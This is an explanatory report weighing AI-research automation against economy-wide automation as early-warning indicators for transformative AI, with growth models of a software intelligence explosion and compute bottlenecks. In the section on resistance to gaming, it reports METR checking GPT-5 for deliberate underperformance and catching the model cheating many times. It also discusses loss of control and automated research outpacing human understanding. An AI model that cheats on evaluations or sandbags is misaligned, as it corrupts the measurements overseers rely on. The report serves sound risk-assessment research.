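# Early-warning indicators for transformative AI: automation of AI research or automation of work across the economy

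## What an early-warning indicator must do, and the two candidates

An early-warning indicator for transformative AI is a measurement that changes early enough for people to act before AI has a large effect. Governments, AI companies and independent testers all want such indicators, but evaluators (the people who test AI systems and study how others use them) have limited money, staff and time, so they must decide which changes to look for first. One candidate is AI taking over the research that produces better AI, which matters most to those who think the improved AI would then do even better research. The other is AI taking over ordinary paid work across the economy, where other researchers expect most of the impact.

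Budgets are small enough to force a choice between the two indicators. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. The study therefore took roughly half a person-year to examine one question at one cooperative company. A comparable study of accountancy or logistics would need other experts, other data and access to many more firms.

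### Two kinds of automation

AI research automation means AI doing the work of developing better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A typical task is debugging a training run, the long computation that produces a model. When the model stops improving halfway through, somebody has to find out whether the cause is a failing machine, bad data or a mistake in the code, and decide whether to continue the run.

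Economy-wide task automation means AI doing paid tasks across many occupations, most of them unrelated to research. One such task is preparing a client's accounts, which involves matching invoices to bank records, asking about the gaps, and applying the tax rules. An AI system that does this well makes accounts cheaper but does not speed up AI research.

Ordinary software engineering is part of both AI research and work across the economy. Chan and colleagues count it as a key component of AI research, and banks and hospitals pay for it too. A rising score on a coding test is therefore evidence for both kinds of automation and cannot distinguish between them on its own.

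Both kinds of automation come in degrees. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes counting AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the figure is arbitrary. The same test can be applied to any sector. Farming would fail it today, because without people its output would fall by 100%, even with good combine harvesters.

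### What "transformative" means

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists adopted this definition in the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), adding that the change would take much less time. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the term, which refers to what happens to the world, from "artificial general intelligence", which refers to what a system can do.

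Much faster economic growth and catastrophe may need different early-warning indicators, because either could happen without the other. A catastrophe, for instance from people losing control of AI systems or using them to build weapons, could come while the growth statistics still look normal. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside. They expect research automation to raise risk by reducing how much of the research humans understand and control, and by leaving everyone less time to react to new abilities. Both could happen without AI first changing the labour market.

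The distinction also explains some disagreements that seem to be about AI itself. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe have come to expect very capable AI soon, but think it will take a long time to change the physical world.

### Ability, use and effect

Discussions of automation often don't distinguish between what an AI system can do in a test, what people use it for, and what effect that use has.

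Most evaluations measure ability. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure doesn't show whether anyone gives the model 12-hour tasks.

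Measuring how much AI is used requires records of its use. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic published in September for its own research. Records also exist for the wider economy. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, though the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations it sampled and most of those concerned coding.

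Effect is harder to measure, because heavy use can change little. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Asking people directly is also difficult, because the gains they report vary with the measure. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of respondents' work, depending on the question.

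Economists describe the step from use to effect with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input. If a laboratory adds 10% more research labour, changes nothing else and makes discoveries 5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. For large changes, the rate of discovery then grows roughly with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes this assumption, treating labour and experimental computing as equally important, and argues that AI must therefore have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than Anthropic's overall progress.

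The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. If firms respond by raising the ratio of AI to human work by 5%, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5; if they raise it by 20%, it is about 2. Below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. Take the same laboratory, multiply its labour by nine and leave its computing fixed. Under the standard formula with equal weights, the results are:

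| Elasticity of substitution | Output after labour rises ninefold | Most that extra labour could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

So the same ninefold gain in labour could more than double output or less than double it, depending on a number that we can't learn by testing the AI system.

### Leading and lagging indicators

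A leading indicator changes before the effect of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same indicator can lag one effect and lead another. For example, the share of a company's code that AI writes lags behind AI's coding ability, but it may well lead a fall in the hiring of programmers.

Toner and colleagues class tests of AI ability as potential leading indicators, because abilities come before adoption, and company records as trailing ones. They note that if AI took over research quickly, firms could sideline their human researchers before any change showed up in hiring and firing. Reviews of past mistakes also lag. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that under a proposal to track how many defects slip past human reviewers, the defects are already there by the time the count rises.

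However, the earlier a signal arrives, the weaker the evidence it tends to give of the effect. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Cotra calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure, because tests are clean and contained while real work is messy. But METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk and asked the company to report more leading indicators. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still listed the absence of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field.

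### Five tests for an indicator

*Lead time* is the interval between the change in the indicator and the effect, minus the time people need to notice and respond. Noticing and responding can take up most of that interval. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If progress was running at about twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated, those weeks were equivalent to more than seven months at the earlier pace. Toner and colleagues raise a related worry about tests of research ability. They rank the tasks from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy,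 and warn that the highest-ranked tasks may yield little data until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how fast AI advances through the lower-ranked tasks.

The *causal link* criterion is whether an indicator measures something that helps cause the effect people fear or hope for. Faster AI progress alone is an ambiguous sign of research automation, because bigger computers also produce it. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors probably played the larger role in late 2025. An evaluator who tracked only the speed of progress would have interpreted both periods the same way.

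*The rate of false alarms and misses* is hard to establish for an event that has never happened, but smaller episodes give some idea. Coding scores were climbing in 2025 when a METR trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down, so treating the scores as a forecast of productivity would have produced a false alarm. A later METR trial pointed the other way but had methodological problems. The misses since then look more serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the outcome, so a regulator worried about losing control of AI should accept more of them than a finance ministry planning its retraining budget.

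*Ease of measurement* covers cost, access and precision, and precision has been getting worse. The 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

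*Resistance to gaming or concealment* matters because both AI systems and companies can distort a reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes checking the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for deliberate underperformance. METR judged that unlikely, but caught the model cheating many times. Companies choose when to publish scores, usually at a product launch, so Cotra would have them release their highest internal score on fixed calendar dates. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Companies can also word a result generously when it is close to a threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic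 publicly reported in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", when METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

An indicator that passed all five tests might still not settle the argument. At CSET's closed-door workshop in July 2025, which included participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas. The two groups kept talking past each other, which Toner and colleagues attribute to different ideas of how automation proceeds.

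If AI raises a company's research productivity by perhaps 20%, that is consistent with four views of what happens next. In the first, each improvement speeds up the next, and the gain grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold. In the second, automation continues, but each advance gives too little help with the following one and abilities plateau. The third view relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI makes half of a job instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only twice as fast. In the fourth, called the "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that research needs and AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very fast with humans still central to it.

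Each group can also explain away evidence against its view. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the fast group sees momentum, while the slow group replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both groups can explain METR's 2026 finding too. A doubled pace of progress, with no obvious bottleneck over the next year, is much closer to what the fast group predicted, but Lorica observes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where the slow group would expect AI to do well.

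The participants also disagreed about how far skill at AI research carries over to other work, and this disagreement bears most directly on the choice between the two candidates. Some found it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other work. Others thought each new field would require costly data and adaptation. Toner and colleagues reduce the dispute to two quantities that evaluators could try to measure, which are how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how far a field depends on slow trial and error in the real world. If both are low, very large effects everywhere could follow soon after AI research is automated. If either is high, changes outside AI companies would lag behind changes inside them, and governments could use that time to respond.

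## How automated AI research could speed itself up

People who expect automated AI research to lead to very rapid progress expect a feedback loop in which better AI software gives a company more or better automated researchers, which then produce better software. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating on the chips the company already owns, which is called a software intelligence explosion. The strength of the loop affects which indicator should come first. If it is strong, most of the time available to respond comes before AI research is fully automated, and an evaluator who waits for effects elsewhere in the economy will be late. AI research is otherwise just an unusually important occupation among the many that AI takes over.

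### Once round the loop

The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. If models could do everything these researchers do, a company might be able to run the equivalent of millions of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way.

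This assumes that AI able to do all the research costs no more to run than current models, but at first it may cost far more. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people, although the thinking time needed would fall as the software improved.

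Suppose automated researchers halve the computing power needed to run each copy of themselves. The same chips can run twice as many copies almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, which will probably be harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to illustrate how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the "fizzle" scenario, and one and a half times as many in the "explosion" scenario.

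| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the loop accelerates only if this difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. In the explosion, doubling times shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

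### The idea production function

Economists describe the same race with an idea production function, which relates research effort to the speed at which a technology improves. The usual version comes from Charles Jones's work on economic growth in the 1990s:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, for instance how much useful work a model does per unit of computation, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. E is the amount of research labour.

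The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the yearly percentage improvement from the same workforce.

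Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting gives:

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is k^λ × A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β. In the long run, r is also the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

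*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05.

Setting E in proportion to A is exactly right only if A measures inference efficiency, which determines how many copies the chips can run. Most of the data concern training efficiency, and better training makes AI researchers more capable without increasing their number. To use the equation anyway, modellers must assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. This assumption could overstate or understate the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model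 from 2019, would arguably change little. By the same reasoning, one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the assumption understates the loop.

### Estimating r from human research

Because r also describes research by people, it can be estimated without a fully automated laboratory, which nobody has yet. The basic method is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson put little weight on their crudest example, which covers algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

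Better data come from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI compared the falling amount of computation needed to train an image-recognition system with the growing number of researchers. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4, because training efficiency leaves out several kinds of improvement. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would not be growing.

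Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out such adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add: better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
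| Subtract: computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Subtract: no new scales of hardware with easy ideas still to find | 1.7 |
| Subtract: returns get worse as software matures | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that r exceeds 1. Only the starting figure comes from directly comparing researchers with results, and the later corrections are much larger than the gap between the final estimate of 1.2 and 1. For instance, one correction doubles r from 1.4 to 2.8. The factor of 2 is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the final estimate to almost exactly 1.

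Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch, measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended below 1.

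Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, computing spending at 1.3, and the training efficiency of language models at 1.1. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. The combined input therefore grew at about 1.15, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. The estimate for language models is thus just below the threshold when effort is measured by one company's staff and computing, but well above it when effort is measured by papers.

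Those estimates describe a period when labour and computing grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour grows. Under the simplest assumption about how the two combine, Ho and Whitfill would multiply every estimate by labour's share, about one-third. All of the estimates would then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing would hold the loop back, but a value of r without this correction is a best case.

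The measurements are also weak. Counting only language papers leaves out work in computer vision that contributed much to residual connections, the shortcuts between neural network layers that language models rely on. Company data leave out academic research. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

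Another problem is that growth in computing may have produced some of the gains these estimates attribute to researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. If many discoveries are like this, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

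Even a perfect estimate from past data might not hold during a software intelligence explosion, when research labour would grow by several factors of ten within a few years. Economists built the equation for whole economies, in which research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

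### From r to a date

Chan, Winter and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable, leaving out any limits from computing or data. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the one before.
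- For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is 3.32/0.39, or about 8.5. Rounding up gives nine doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how often software improvements double training efficiency.
- The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year's progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. The first three doublings take ten and a half months, while the last three take two months. The last four, a sixteenfold improvement, would fit into the sixteen weeks that passed before METR published its review of Anthropic's July models.

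However, the date is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the data still give a reliable estimate of the ratio r = λ/β, even if not of each exponent. But the timetable depends on the difference between the exponents. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, β becomes 0.43. The tenfold acceleration then needs about 20 doublings, takes about 37 months, and requires software to become a million times better instead of about 500 times.

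The calculation also starts from the current pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of automated researchers first start work. A large jump could matter more than r in the first year. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is only 0.7 but full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

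### How large the explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden include this jump in a simulation that they run many times with different values for each uncertain quantity. They define full automation as the point when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less because researchers get in one another's way and have to share the computing power for experiments. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, that software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

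They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Software and computing have each recently contributed about half of overall progress, so matching three years of it through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

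The 60% includes cases without a self-sustaining explosion. If the pace of software progress jumped eightfold and then held steady for a year, with r at exactly 1, that year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. Much of the probability therefore depends on the size of the initial jump. This is useful for evaluators because partial automation should already produce part of the jump, which they can try to measure.

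Fitting ten years of progress into one also requires acceleration to continue for a long time, but in this model r falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, the best performance that any software could get from the hardware. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. They base this on estimates that the system would need 100 to 1,000,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning, and that human learning is far from optimal. For instance, a person takes in little data, and most of it has nothing to do with their profession. They admit that this part involves a lot of guesswork.

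With the authors' median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after software has improved by a little under two factors of ten. Progress then slows, though from a very high speed. To make thirty years of progress in one year, software would need to improve by thirty factors of ten, or AI would have to discover a radically different way of making progress. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages.

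### What infinite growth in the equations means

If the sum in the tenfold calculation continues forever, it comes to about 19 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good two months after progress became ten times faster, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody working on these models seems to expect one in reality, but the shape of the curve affects what an evaluator should look for. Ord has worked out which equations produce a singularity.

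If dA/dt is proportional to A raised to a fixed power, any power above 1 gives a singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite date. But growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, the growth rate keeps rising, yet A is finite at every date. The time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/(dA/dt) with respect to A, from its starting level to infinity, so a singularity occurs only if that integral is finite.

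Such equations also treat improvement as continuous, whereas a real loop proceeds in steps. A company designs a model, trains it and then sets it to work on the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the improvements are. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into two years, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have no finite total.

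Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens each generation, become a very fast exponential once generations can't get much shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. This would still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the loop never accelerated further, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

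A measure can also become infinite while a system's abilities remain limited. METR's time horizon would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task in the test, but that system might still be poor at learning new skills or at other kinds of work.

The growth rate alone can't show whether a singularity is coming. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite for ever, though the early months could look like the start of a singularity. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, and noisy data make this harder still when r is close to 1, as in several published estimates. Generation time is easier to observe, because a company can calculate it from its own records. Ord suggests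 requiring leading developers to report it, especially for the long initial training of each model and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

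## What could hold the research loop back

Automated researchers can multiply quickly on a fixed stock of chips, but experiments also use computing power, people may still have to do some of the work, researchers can duplicate one another's efforts, and training a large model takes months. Any of these constraints could stop the loop from accelerating even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about how soon these constraints would stop the acceleration.

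### Computing power for experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the computing power for such experiments would probably run short early in a software intelligence explosion. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimenting is below 1, an AI company would then need more chips to keep accelerating its research. AI could help make those chips, but only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply that chain.

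Nobody had a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett used the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7. They write that at this value the loop would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, who disputes the argument, was unsure how they reached the tenfold figure, but the growth equation gives a similar result. If labour and computing matter equally at the start, 1% more labour produces 0.5% more research. Once labour has grown tenfold, 1% more labour produces only 0.27% more. The loop then keeps accelerating only if r times 0.27 is above 1, so r would have to exceed 3.7, which is higher than nearly all published estimates.

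Erdil and Barnett also point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress of any software field, each at three to four times a year. This suggests that computing matters, but labour might still be able to replace it. They accept that their evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual, and they conclude only that an explosion from software alone is unlikely.

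Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses the elasticity to calculate how much faster progress could become if a company had unlimited researchers but a fixed number of chips. The table shows this limit for several elasticities, with labour and computing weighted equally. The middle column instead uses the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation.

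| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 17 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and has doubts about one below 30. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from extra thought. He therefore expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. That range comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so it is no better measured than the figure from manufacturing.

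His objections to using the manufacturing figure at all are more convincing. Economists estimate such elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but in an explosion it would change by several factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in weeks. The data also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

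The speed limit also depends on the starting point. For a company with the same chips but only one slow researcher, the formula implies that adding researchers could never make it more than five times as fast, which is plainly wrong.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing probably wouldn't prevent the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. The table is a little less favourable to that conclusion. If the elasticity is 0.83, the low end of his range, the first 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast, compared with 30 times if the elasticity is 1. A tenfold speedup would still be an enormous change. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion, in which software improvements alone have the same effect within a year as 100,000 times more training computation.

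### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Another of Davidson's objections could make the elasticity irrelevant. Research needs experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers and experiments then grow together, so how easily one can replace the other no longer matters, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1.

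This works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of ability. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, better software doesn't let the company run more of these experiments, because it improves small and large runs equally.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity under both assumptions. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how much the companies changed their mix of staff and computing as the relative prices of the two changed.

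Counting all research computing equally gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. Counting the number of near-frontier experiments instead, meaning research computing divided by the computing used for training, gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

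The results differ because, relative to wages, computing became far cheaper, but training runs grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies bought much more computing per employee, as they would if it could replace researchers. They also spent a growing share of their money on near-frontier experiments despite the higher price, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

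Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion requires in each case:

- With an elasticity above 1, r must be above 1.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1.
- With an elasticity below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

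Neither estimate settles the question. The companies don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate uses better data, but if total computing were the right measure, taking account of the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

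Davidson observes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If such experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large training runs. They illustrate an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Automated researchers might then find excellent algorithms that companies don't yet have enough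 compute to use.

An evaluator could learn more by testing how well AI extrapolates from small experiments. A researcher who can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size can try a thousand times as many ideas with the same computing. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but if AI became much better at it than people are, computing would be less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill propose randomised experiments, while Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

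### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Until AI can do all the research, the tasks left to people can hold up everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

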